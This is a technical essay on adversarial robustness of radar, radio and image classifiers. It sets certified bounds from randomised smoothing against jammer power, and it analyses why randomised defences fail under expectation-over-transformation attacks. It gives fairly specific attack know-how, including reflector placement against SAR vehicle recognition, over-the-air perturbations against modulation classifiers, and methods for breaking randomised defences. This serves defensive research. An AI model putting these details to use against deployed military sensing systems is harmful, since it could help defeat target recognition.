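A certificate holds against every attack algorithm, including those not yet invented, even if the attacker knows the model's weights and the entire defence. Its generality resembles that of a sidelobe canceller, which can reject almost any waveform from the directions it covers.

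A robustness certificate covers only the input changes its builders chose to include. When they encounter others, such as patches or rotations, they have to develop another kind of certificate, much as they would add another round of adversarial training.

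## Certificates for radar and radio classifiers, measured in jammer power

For learned models that identify radio signals or recognise vehicles in radar images, a certificate can state how much jamming the model withstands, because an attacker has to get energy into the receiver to alter the signal there. How much energy arrives depends on the transmitter's power, its antenna and its distance. Changes to a photograph's pixels have no comparable physical limit, and a printed sticker costs about the same whether it changes them by 8/255 or by half the brightness scale.

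### From a certified radius to a power limit

A digital receiver records a signal as a series of complex samples, each a pair of real numbers that give the wave's strength and phase at one moment. The squared size of a sample is proportional to its power, so the sum of the squared sizes measures the signal's energy. If a jammer adds $\delta_i$ to sample $i$, the sum of $|\delta_i|^2$ is both the jamming energy that the receiver collected and the square of the distance that randomised smoothing certifies.

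Suppose a classifier examines $N$ samples with average power $P$. A certificate of radius $R$ then covers every jamming signal for which

$$\frac{J}{S} < \frac{R^2}{N P}.$$

Suppose a signal has 128 samples with unit average power, and the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 for each real value. If the winning label has a probability of at least 0.99, the smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.58. The certificate then covers jamming with energy up to the square of the radius, 0.34. The signal's energy is 128, so this limit is about 26 dB below the signal.

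The table shows how this limit changes with the winning label's probability. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which the one-watt jammer from the Navy handbook's example is used to mislead a classifier that identifies aircraft from their radar echoes.

| Winning label's probability | Certified radius | Strongest jamming covered | Range at which the Navy jammer is that weak |
|---|---|---|---|
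| 0.9 | 0.32 | 31 dB below the signal | 0.4 km |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 26 dB below | 0.8 km |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 23 dB below | 1.0 km |
| 0.99993 (all 100,000 copies agree) | 0.95 | 21.5 dB below | 1.3 km |

In the Navy example, the aircraft is 31 kilometres away and the jamming is 6.25 dB stronger than the echo. That is 32 dB stronger than the certificate covers at a probability of 0.99. A modern Doppler radar can still detect a target when the jamming is about 10 dB stronger than the echo, so the certificate's limit is about 36 dB below the jamming such a radar can tolerate.

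The certified limit is also far below the noise that the defender adds. The smoothing noise has a power of 0.125 per sample, only 9 dB below the signal, and the classifier still gives the same label to 99% of the noisy copies. It can therefore cope with random noise about 17 dB stronger than the jamming it can certify. The difference allows for a jammer that knows the signal and the classifier exactly and puts all its energy into the most damaging waveform. For a winning probability $p_A$, with all other labels sharing the rest, the ratio of smoothing noise to certified jamming is

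$$\frac{2N}{\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\right]^2}.$$

A longer signal increases this ratio. As with larger images, the certificate gets no worse overall if the extra samples let the classifier tolerate enough extra noise.

The limit applies to the jammer's energy over the whole signal, so the jammer can concentrate that energy in a short burst. A burst that hits only one of the 128 samples stays within the certificate even if it is just 5 dB weaker than the signal in that sample.

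Better classifiers could raise the limit, but never above the signal's own power. A jammer with that much power could transmit the signal's exact negative and cancel it at the receiver. Signals of every type would then look identical, so no classifier can be certified correct at that level on signals of two different types. Radars can work in stronger jamming than this because ordinary noise doesn't match the echo closely enough to cancel it.

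*Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, a 2026 survey, recommends this sort of conversion. It argues that transmit power, bandwidth and timing constrain over-the-air attackers, and that certificates should use quantities such as signal-to-noise ratio instead of abstract distances. For raw samples, these ratios and distances are nearly equivalent, as the formula above shows. The conversion is harder when a receiver filters, rescales or decodes the signal before classification, because each step can change the jamming and the signal by different amounts.

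### Adding the radar's own defences

A classifier only has to withstand the jamming that the radar doesn't remove first. Suppose noise from a stand-off jammer would arrive 10 dB stronger than the signal, but frequency agility over 50 channels cuts it by 17 dB and sidelobe cancellation by another 20 dB. The remaining noise is 27 dB below the signal, which is 1 dB inside the 26 dB limit. The certificate would still cover this noise with a winning probability of 0.98, but not with 0.97.

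This engineering argument proves nothing about any particular engagement. The certificate is a theorem about what reaches the classifier, but the 37 dB of reductions are typical values that an opponent will try to lower. The margin is only about 1 dB, so lowering them slightly would be enough to eliminate it.

The 17 dB, for example, assumes that the jammer spreads its power evenly over all 50 channels. If it jams only 37 of them, the noise in those channels rises by 1.3 dB, and roughly three pulses in four fall outside the certificate. The 20 dB of cancellation depends on how many jammers there are, where they are and how quickly they switch. If two jammers reduced it to 3 dB, the remaining noise would be only 10 dB below the signal. The two defences can also interfere with each other, because an antenna's sidelobes change with frequency, so the canceller may have to readjust after every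 hop.

Frequency agility does not reduce the signal from a coherent repeater, which copies each pulse on the right frequency. A canceller might still reduce a steady repeated signal arriving through the sidelobes by 20 dB, but short false echoes could get through before it adjusted. If the repeater is on the target, it is in the main beam, so neither defence reduces its signal.

The certificate requires more suppression than the radar needs against ordinary noise. The classifier in the example tolerates random noise 9 dB below the signal, so the radar would have to remove only about 19 dB. The other 17 dB that the certificate requires is needed only if an opponent can deliver a waveform designed to fool the classifier. Several groups have tested how hard that is.

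### Sending an attack through a radio channel

Most of these tests attack modulation classifiers, which identify how a transmitter encodes data in a wave, for example by changing its phase or amplitude. A military may use a receiver to identify the modulation before deciding whether to intercept or jam a transmission.

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard classifier and a public dataset of 220,000 simulated signals, each with 128 complex samples and one of 11 modulation types. The paper simulates the path from the jammer to the receiver, including the random fading that reflections cause. Earlier researchers had mostly added their attacks directly to the receiver's data.

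An attack designed without accounting for this path had almost no effect at low power, because distance weakened the signal and the channel changed its phase. At 5 GHz, for instance, the wavelength is 6 centimetres, so moving the jammer 3 centimetres closer reverses the sign of every jamming sample. A signal designed to push the classifier toward an error would then push it away from that error.

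When the attacker knew the channel exactly and shaped the signal to suit it, the classifier's accuracy fell substantially. But a signal shaped for one receiver had no effect on another receiver with a different channel. The attacker had to design a waveform for both channels together to fool both receivers.

In simulations by Kim and colleagues, knowing the channel helped an attacker more than knowing the transmitted signal. An attack that used the exact channel and 40 signals collected earlier did better than one that used the exact signal but only the channel's statistics. Kim and colleagues assumed that the jamming arrived synchronized with the signal.

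Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, tested attacks between two real radios 4 to 16 feet apart. The attacks were meant to hide friendly transmissions from an enemy's classifier. They wanted a waveform that a separate device could broadcast without knowing the message or matching its timing, so they designed one fixed perturbation to work on many signals.

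The shape of the perturbation mattered. Noise of the same strength and the perturbation with its samples shuffled both had very little effect. In one demonstration, the perturbation could have a size of up to 8 over 1,024 samples. If the signals had unit average power, the largest perturbation was 12 dB below the signal, which is weak for radar jamming but much stronger than the 26 dB certificate allows.

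At 4 feet, accuracy was 5.4 points lower than in simulation for ordinary signals and 3.7 points lower for attacked ones, so the attack still worked over the real channel. The conditions favored the attacker, though, because a cable synchronized the two radios' clocks. In a separate simulation, Sandler and colleagues added noise after the attack, and enough noise eliminated the effect of the fixed perturbations. Perturbations computed for each individual signal still worked when the noise was as strong as they were, but each one takes several gradient calculations. A radio that handles 10 million samples a second processes 1,024 of them in about a tenth of a millisecond, which leaves very little time for those calculations.

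Physical limits also weakened attacks on Wi-Fi sensing, in which a model recognises people or their movements from the way they disturb Wi-Fi signals. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, attacked five models on four data sets. When they required the perturbations to keep the patterns that real signals have over time, frequency and antennas, attacks succeeded far less often and took more computation. They conclude that the usual unconstrained tests greatly overestimate the danger of over-the-air attacks.

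A certificate's power limit does not account for any of this. The limit is low partly because the certificate covers an attacker who knows the channel to within a fraction of a wavelength, even if no such attacker exists.

### Smoothing a modulation classifier

Kim and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing as a defence. They added noisy copies of each signal, usually ten, to the training set. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.005, the extra copies improved accuracy at every jamming strength they tested, probably because the original training set was small for the size of the network. Stronger noise reduced accuracy against weak jamming but improved it against strong jamming.

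To classify a signal, the classifier labelled 20 noisy copies of it and counted the labels. In one example, an attack had made the receiver mistake QAM64 modulation for the similar QAM16. The labels split 14 to 6 in favour of QAM64, which was too close for 95% confidence, so the classifier abstained. In another, all 20 copies received the correct label and the classifier accepted it.

Kim and colleagues report these votes without a certified radius, but one can be calculated from the smoothing formula. If all 20 votes agree, the label's probability is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence. The radius is then about 1.1 times the noise's standard deviation, which for 128 complex samples corresponds to jamming 23 dB below the smoothing noise. A unanimous vote therefore shows that the label is stable under noise, but guarantees it only against jamming much weaker than that noise.

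*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did calculate certified radii on the same collection of signals, using 10,000 noisy copies of each signal and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if every copy gets the same label, these settings certify the classifier only against jamming at least 14 dB weaker than the smoothing noise.

The paper's main addition was a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. The original signals had most of their energy at low frequencies, while two common attacks spread energy more widely. If the filter comes after the smoothing noise, it counts as part of the classifier and the radius formula stays the same. If it comes before, the radius must be divided by the filter's Lipschitz constant. In tests without certificates, filtering combined with random noise raised accuracy by an average of 19.4 points against a single-step attack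 and 18.2 points against a multi-step one.

The filter is closer to a threat-specific fix than the smoothing is. It helps because those attacks happened to spread their energy across frequencies, and an attacker who knows the cutoff can keep the jamming energy below it. The certificate would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the attack's spectrum, but much of the measured gain might disappear. The filter improved the signal-to-perturbation ratio by about 1.3 dB on average for ten of the 11 modulation types, but worsened it by 6.8 dB for single-sideband AM, where it removed far more signal than perturbation.

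Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that smoothing gave higher certified accuracy than adversarial training. Both they and Kim and colleagues say adversarial training relies on knowing the attack in advance. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) says most such methods generalise poorly to attacks missing from training. The criticism is fair for training on attacked signals prepared beforehand, which is how Zhang, Zhong and colleagues describe adversarial training. It applies less well to multi-step adversarial training, which on photographs held up fairly well against unfamiliar attack algorithms.

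### Reflectors in radar images

An attacker trying to fool a classifier that recognises vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images would have to break into the radar's computer to change individual pixels. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) therefore proposed placing objects near the vehicle to add chosen bright spots to the image. It used the same physical model of radar reflections that *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) had used to choose where the spots should go.

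Much of a radar's general hardening does nothing against a reflector. The reflector's echo has the right frequency and code and comes from the same direction as the vehicle's. Agility doesn't weaken it, a canceller can't remove it without also removing the vehicle's echo, and a home-on-jam missile has no transmission to follow. More radar power strengthens both echoes by the same factor. The ratio between them equals the ratio of the reflector's radar cross-section to the vehicle's at any range.

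A certificate for radar images could state a limit on that ratio. If it covered added echoes up to 26 dB below the vehicle's own, a certificate for a vehicle with a cross-section of 10 square metres would cover reflectors with a combined cross-section of up to about 0.026 square metres. The one-foot reflector that RAND described has a cross-section of up to 500 square metres, roughly 19,000 times as much.

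In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated how well an attacker could use such reflectors without knowing where the radar would be. Earlier attacks assumed the attacker knew the radar's direction and could point every reflector at it. A corner reflector works over about a quarter of a circle, so the researchers pointed four reflectors, each 30 centimetres wide, in different directions. A search program then chose the reflectors' positions and angles. The images came from MSTAR, a set of real radar images the US military collected in the 1990s, which shows ten types of military vehicle. The classifier was 99.6% accurate without the attack.

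| Reflectors | What the attacker knew about the radar's direction | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Four, positions and tilts random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four, optimised | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised | Nothing | 82.2% |
| One, optimised | To within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, optimised | Exactly | Up to 99.2% |

The random arrangement shows that bright spots alone did little harm. Randomly placed reflectors also left RAND's detector unaffected. The 99.2% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers tested each reflector on the same image they had used to position it.

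An attacker may also have to work without the real classifier or real images. Reflectors positioned to fool one model fooled others up to 76.9% of the time. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) designed attacks using a model trained on synthetic images and tested them on models trained on measured ones. Adding three scatterers succeeded 26% of the time on average, or 35% with an improved method.

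All of these attacks were simulated. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a radar-image classifier. Their simulation adds the reflectors' echoes to the vehicle's but ignores signals that bounce between the two. It also ignores shadowing, so a reflector behind a turret would still be visible in the simulation. Some of the chosen positions might block a hatch or a sight, and the crew would have to set the reflectors up again whenever the vehicle moved relative to them.

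A jammer could in principle darken part of an image instead of adding bright spots. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed a patch that subtracts brightness from ships. In a digital test on 100 images, it cut a detector's average precision from 97.9% to 37.2%, while the best rival patch cut it to 64.0%. The comparison favours the new patch because they placed it using the ships' known positions and placed the rival patches at random.

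Zhang, Qin and Wang suggest that a jammer could produce the patch by transmitting a signal that partly cancels the ship's echo, but they didn't test this. To weaken the echo by 20 dB, a signal of equal strength would have to be within about 6 degrees of exactly opposite phase, which at a wavelength of 3 centimetres allows a path-length error of only half a millimetre. A phase error of more than 60 degrees would make the ship brighter.

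### Defending radar-image classifiers

Some researchers still measure defences against changes to individual pixels. *ARMOR* (2026) treats adversarial training as a particularly effective defence for radar-image classifiers and defines robustness as accuracy under a multi-step pixel attack. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) calls such attacks hardly feasible in practice because they require access to the radar's system. It focuses instead on images altered by scatterers, which it detects with a network that estimates its own uncertainty.

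Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, tested both kinds of attack on MSTAR images, comparing ordinary randomised smoothing with a defence they call semantic smoothing. Semantic smoothing uses a generative model to redraw the vehicle as it might appear on radar from other directions, then takes a vote among the classifier's labels for these views. The table gives accuracy with 100 noisy copies for randomised smoothing and ten generated views for semantic smoothing.

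| Attack | No defence | Noise, $\sigma = 0.002$ | Noise, $\sigma = 0.02$ | Generated views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.5% | 20.0% | 94.7% |
| Multi-step pixel changes up to 0.001 | 44.0% | 59.6% | 20.4% | 95.5% |
| Multi-step pixel changes up to 0.005 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.6% | 94.2% |
| One simulated scatterer | 59.2% | 62.9% | 17.4% | 90.9% |
| Three simulated scatterers | 30.5% | 27.6% | 16.2% | 85.6% |

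Ordinary smoothing either barely helped or ruined the classifier. Its certificates could not have covered these pixel attacks at either noise level. With 100 noisy copies, a unanimous vote certifies a distance of at most 1.5 times $\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence, which is 0.003 for the weaker noise and 0.03 for the stronger, but changing every pixel of a 128 by 128 image by 0.001 moves it 0.128.

The test may also understate how well smoothing works. Brignac and colleagues describe a single pretrained classifier and don't mention training it on noisy images, a standard step that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues included for radio signals. A classifier trained on such noise might not have fallen to 20% on unaltered images. Small differences between the columns mean little, because the paper describes a test set of 500 images, but the undefended percentages under attack fit 495 images and nearly all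 the others fit 550.

The generated views did far better and held up against scatterers as well as pixel changes. But they come with no certificate, and none of the attacks accounted for the defence. An attacker who knew about the generative model could look for reflector positions that made it generate views of the wrong vehicle. Brignac and colleagues leave such attacks, and tests of the generative model's own robustness, to future work.

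## Why randomness protects a radar better than a classifier

If a radar hops at random among 50 channels and a jammer can't follow it, the jammer has to cover all 50, which takes 50 times the power of jamming one. Researchers have tried to protect classifiers in a similar way. Some classifiers resize, blur or otherwise transform each image at random before labelling it, while others pick at random among several models. An attacker who doesn't know which transformation or model will come next can't tailor an altered image to it.

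Randomised smoothing also adds random noise, but it uses the noise to prove a bound and doesn't depend on secrecy. Most other randomised defences have no such proof. Their value depends on how hard it is to find one alteration that works against nearly every random choice the defence might make. Such an alteration is the image attacker's equivalent of barrage jamming, and finding one has usually been feasible.

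### One alteration against every choice

The standard way to find such an alteration is expectation over transformation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used it against randomised defences. If $t$ is the defence's random transformation, the attacker looks for the alteration $\delta$ that solves

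$$\max_{x+\delta \in T(x)} \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\ell(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attacker can therefore draw ten transformations, average their gradients, take a step and repeat with new draws. The attacker needs to know how the defence makes its random choices, but not which choice it will make next.

One defence that Athalye and colleagues broke resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. When its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of combinations, it still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. They called an attack on a much larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation to cut that accuracy to zero,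 even when they counted an alteration as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off a random selection of a network's internal signals. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and reduced the defended network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero with changes of up to about 8/255 per pixel.

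They also broke defences that drop random pixels and fill them in, or rebuild an image from small pieces of clean ones. The best of these had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, which its designers had attributed to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Some of the steps had no useful gradient, so the attack substituted an approximate one, and accuracy again fell to zero.

### Larger sets of transformations

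Later designers added more randomness. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies randomly chosen transformations in random order from a large set that includes noise, blurring, colour changes and cropping. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and found that its original test had used poor approximations of the gradients. They then tuned a similar defence to make it as strong as they could, and designed a better attack on it.

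The table shows their results on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255, and on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

| Defence | No attack | Earlier attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaRT, Imagenette | 88.1% | 52.3% | 25.2% |
| Tuned defence, Imagenette | 89.0% | 70.8% | 6.3% |
| Tuned defence, CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 33.8% | 29.9% |

The earlier attack on the tuned defence already used the original form of expectation over transformation. The stronger version averages the classifier's scores before calculating the loss, and uses momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. Without momentum, it reduced Imagenette accuracy only to 51%.

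Under AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, the randomized classifier kept 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette, even with averaging over ten draws. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that AutoAttack's component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may just be due to a lucky draw. A designer who relied on this benchmark would have thought the defence almost unbreakable.

Adversarial training alone did better than the tuned defence, with 37.1% accuracy on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10. Combining the two lowered accuracy to 8.7% and 41.3%. This may be because the attack needs over a thousand steps to reach its full effect, and the researchers could run only 50 during training.

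### What a fixed alteration costs

Simple geometry gives a first estimate of how much protection randomness should provide. Suppose a defence has $N$ equally likely random choices. Each choice has a direction in which a small alteration does the most damage, and this maximum damage is the same for all $N$. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between any two of these directions. If $c = 1$, the directions are identical, and if $c = 0$, an alteration designed for one choice has no effect on another, to first order.

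The best fixed alteration points along the sum of the $N$ directions. If each direction is a vector of length 1, their sum has length $\sqrt{N+N(N-1)c}$. Dividing by $N$ gives the share of the tailored alterations' average effect that the fixed one keeps:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}}.$$

Because power is proportional to the square of an alteration's size, the attacker needs $N/(1+(N-1)c)$ times the power to match the average effect of tailored alterations.

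| Cosine $c$ | Extra power with 50 choices | Extra power with unlimited choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 times (17 dB) | No limit |
| 0.03 | 20 times (13 dB) | 33 times (15 dB) |
| 0.1 | 8.5 times (9.3 dB) | 10 times (10 dB) |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times (2.9 dB) | 2 times (3 dB) |

The cosine between separate radio channels is zero because the receiver's filter rejects energy outside the current channel. Each new channel therefore increases the power the jammer needs. If the cosine $c$ is above zero, the required power grows by at most a factor of $1/c$, however many choices the defender adds. The 12,500 combinations of image size and position would force the attacker to use 41 dB more power if they were unrelated, but many of them produce almost the same image.

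### Correlations in real classifiers

Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much the gradients differed between random draws of their tuned defence. They kept only the signs of each gradient and reported a variance of 0.97. They define this variance as one minus the average cosine between draws, so the average cosine was about 0.03. It rose to about 0.06 when all the draws in a step used the same order of transformations.

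According to the formula, the attacker should need up to 33 times the power when the cosine is 0.03. The defence still fell to 6.3%, so high correlation can't fully explain its failure.

Randomness protects a classifier partly because gradients from different random draws are only weakly correlated, which makes the best fixed direction harder to find. An attacker can overcome this with more computation. If two gradients typically have a cosine of 0.03, the average of ten has a cosine of about 0.49 with the true average direction, and the average of 100 has a cosine of about 0.87. Momentum helps the attacker in the same way, by combining gradients from many steps.

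The attacker may also have more power than it needs. In the CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A limit of 8/255 on each value allows a total distance of up to 1.74, which is 25 times as far and equivalent to 28 dB more power. Even 50 unrelated choices would use up only 17 dB of that, so they might not protect this image. A jammer with 28 dB of excess power could also overcome hopping, but it would have to carry a transmitter over 600 times as powerful as it otherwise needed.

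The cosine of 0.03 could also hide agreement on the gradient values that matter most, because keeping only the signs gives tiny values as much weight as large ones. The formula assumes that the directions stay the same as the image changes, but over a thousand steps, an attack can move to a region where the draws agree more.

Separately trained models may have less in common than random transformations of one model's input. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found that networks with the same design but different starting weights had widely scattered adversarial examples. But it plotted them on only two randomly selected input values at a time, which reveals little about the angles between them when the input has thousands of values. RAND's spare models remained vulnerable to attacks developed on a substitute model.

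### Switching between models

A randomised ensemble keeps several models and picks one at random for each input. It takes about as much computation to run as a single model, whereas an ordinary ensemble runs all of its models and combines their outputs.

Suppose a defender has models A and B and picks each half the time. For some images, no allowed alteration fools A, but at least one fools B. Switching halves the accuracy on these images compared with always using A. On images where A can be fooled, switching helps only if no single alteration fools both models, and the defender is then right half the time. Switching improves overall accuracy only if there are more images of this second kind than of the first.

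*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) found that such ensembles were more vulnerable than a standard adversarially trained model. Earlier tests had suggested the opposite because the usual adaptive attack, which follows the average gradient, can fail against them. For example, if two models' gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel and give the attack no direction to follow, even though moving either way might fool one of the models. Their attack, ARC, succeeded in cases where the usual one failed. A later analysis, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), works out when switching between models can help and how often to use each one.

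### One draw or an average

A classifier that uses a single random draw can give different answers to the same image, so an attacker can keep trying until one is wrong. If every attacked image had a 70% chance of a correct label on each draw, ten independent tries would produce at least one error 97% of the time. A frequency-hopping radio link with error-correcting coding can tolerate occasional interference, but a single wrong label may be enough to get an attacker past a security check.

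Defenders can make a classifier's answer more stable by averaging many random draws, but this removes the unpredictability. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that the full average is a deterministic classifier, so a fair test must attack that average, with enough draws to estimate it accurately. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that doesn't use it in a principled way.

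Unpredictability may still matter when each answer uses only one random draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies defences that clean images with a randomised generative model. It argues that expectation over transformation is a transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against the average over draws and then faces a single draw. The paper tests this by designing alterations for one fixed set of random values and trying them on another. How well they transfer depends on how similar the responses to an alteration are across draws, which the formula's cosine is meant to capture.

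### Recent attempts

*DRIFT* (2025) tries to lower the cosine by making its random filters respond differently to the same alteration. With changes of up to 4/255, it kept between 50% and about 60% accuracy on three networks under attacks that averaged over its randomness. BaRT and JPEG compression fell below 10% on two of those networks. But these attacks took only 40 steps, while Sitawarin and colleagues needed a thousand or more, so longer attacks might lower DRIFT's accuracy.

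*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tested a randomised classifier with attacks of 10 to 100 steps, estimating each gradient from five random draws. Accuracy fell each time the number of steps increased. The paper reasonably takes this as evidence that the gradients helped the attack, but the decline also suggests that more than 100 steps would have lowered accuracy further.

The same classifier scored 86.8% on unaltered images and 81.8% against Square Attack, which uses only a model's output scores. Randomness makes this kind of attack harder because the scores change from one query to the next. An attacker can repeat each query and average the scores, but halving the noise takes four times as many queries.

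*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested Square Attack with this averaging on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one randomised defence and about 70% against two others. The paper's own defence, which multiplies the scores by a random factor, did better, especially when the factor could vary widely. It protects only against attackers who rely on those scores, so someone with a copy of the model could ignore it.

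*MOAT* (2026) defends image models against inputs designed to waste their computing time. It uses random transformations that take little computation, and argues that averaging over them would make an attack much slower. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the model more robust. They are right about an attacker who prepares a sticker or an image file in advance, but a jammer fails if it finds the right frequency after the echo has passed. *MOAT* also warns that too much randomness reduces accuracy on ordinary images. By contrast, a radio can usually add channels without making its signal harder to read.

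### What a shared secret does for a radio link

Communication theory helps explain why random choices protect a radio link so well. An arbitrarily varying channel is a model of a link whose conditions an opponent can change for every symbol. Its capacity is the highest data rate at which a sender and receiver can make errors as rare as they like by using long enough codes.

Suppose the sender and the jammer each transmit 0 or 1, and the receiver gets the sum. A sum of 1 could mean that the sender transmitted 1 and the jammer 0, or the reverse. If the jammer transmits a valid codeword, the receiver gets the sum of two codewords and can't tell which came from the sender. So the capacity is zero, however long the code is.

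If the sender and receiver secretly choose a new code at random for each message, the jammer no longer knows which sequences are valid. Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian found the capacity of such links in 1960. For each random mixture of the jammer's options, there is a best rate the sender could achieve, and the capacity is the lowest of these rates. In the example, the jammer's best choice is to flip a fair coin for every symbol, which still leaves the link a capacity of half a bit per symbol. *Codes for Adversaries* (Dey, Jaggi and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach as a game in which the random code is a mixed strategy.

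The secret can be small. Ahlswede (1978), in *Elimination of Correlation in Random Codes for Arbitrarily Varying Channels*, proved that about $n^2$ codes are enough for long messages of $n$ symbols. For 1,000 symbols, that would be a million codes, and 20 shared bits could select one. Classifiers are therefore unlikely to be short of randomness, since the random resizing defence already uses nearly 14 bits per image.

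Csiszar and Narayan (1989), in *Capacity of the Gaussian Arbitrarily Varying Channel*, analysed links on which the sender and jammer have limited power. If $\Gamma$ is the sender's power, $\Lambda$ the jammer's and $\sigma^2$ the power of the background noise, the capacity without a shared secret is

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{\Gamma}{\Lambda+\sigma^2}\right) \quad \text{if } \Lambda < \Gamma,$$

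and zero otherwise. Sarwate and Gastpar (2012), in *Relaxing the Gaussian AVC*, explain that a jammer with at least the sender's power can imitate the sender. They also cite an earlier result by Hughes and Narayan that, with a shared secret, the formula holds at any jamming power. With no background noise, the capacities in bits per sample are:

| Jammer's power | With a shared secret | Without one |
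|---|---|---|
| Half the sender's | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Equal to the sender's | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ten times the sender's | 0.07 | 0 |

A link needs a shared secret to work against a jammer that can match the sender's power, but the secret doesn't change the link's capacity against a weaker jammer. *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) generalises this to noise that varies between parts of the signal, where the need for a secret depends on whether the jammer has enough power to imitate the sender convincingly.

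*Classical-Quantum Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channel* (2017) finds that, for links that carry quantum signals, shared randomness is useless if the jammer knows it. Ahlswede also shows that random codes bring no benefit when the jammer knows the exact word the sender is about to transmit. A repeater jammer nearly has this knowledge, so a radar can rely only on the jammer's copy of the pulse arriving late.

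### What carries over to classifiers

Classifiers and radio links both gain some protection by choosing randomly after the attacker has committed to an attack. A fair test of either uses the fixed attack that works best across the whole range of choices. Expectation over transformation searches for that attack, much as Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian's formula involves finding the jammer's most damaging mixture.

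The protection from a shared code doesn't extend to classifiers, because it depends on a sender who uses the code. A radar transmits the signal whose echo it later receives, but a camera usually records whatever light reaches it, with no code to distinguish the original scene from an alteration. Any random change a classifier makes to the image also applies to the alteration, as with RAND's shuffled pixels.

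Dey and colleagues classify jammers by how much of the transmission they can see before they act, from nothing to the entire codeword. An attacker altering a digital photograph usually has the whole original, and so resembles the jammer who sees the entire codeword. An attacker making a sticker for a road sign knows less, because the distance, angle and lighting will vary, but can use expectation over transformation, a method designed to handle this variation.

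A secret can still make a classifier harder to copy. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) scrambles each input with a modified form of the AES cipher before the model processes it. Attackers without the key have trouble building a good substitute model, and even one round of the cipher greatly reduced the success of attacks developed on other models. The paper doesn't claim to stop every such attack. If the key leaked, an attacker could reproduce the scrambling and attack the actual model, so the defenders would need to change the key and probably retrain.
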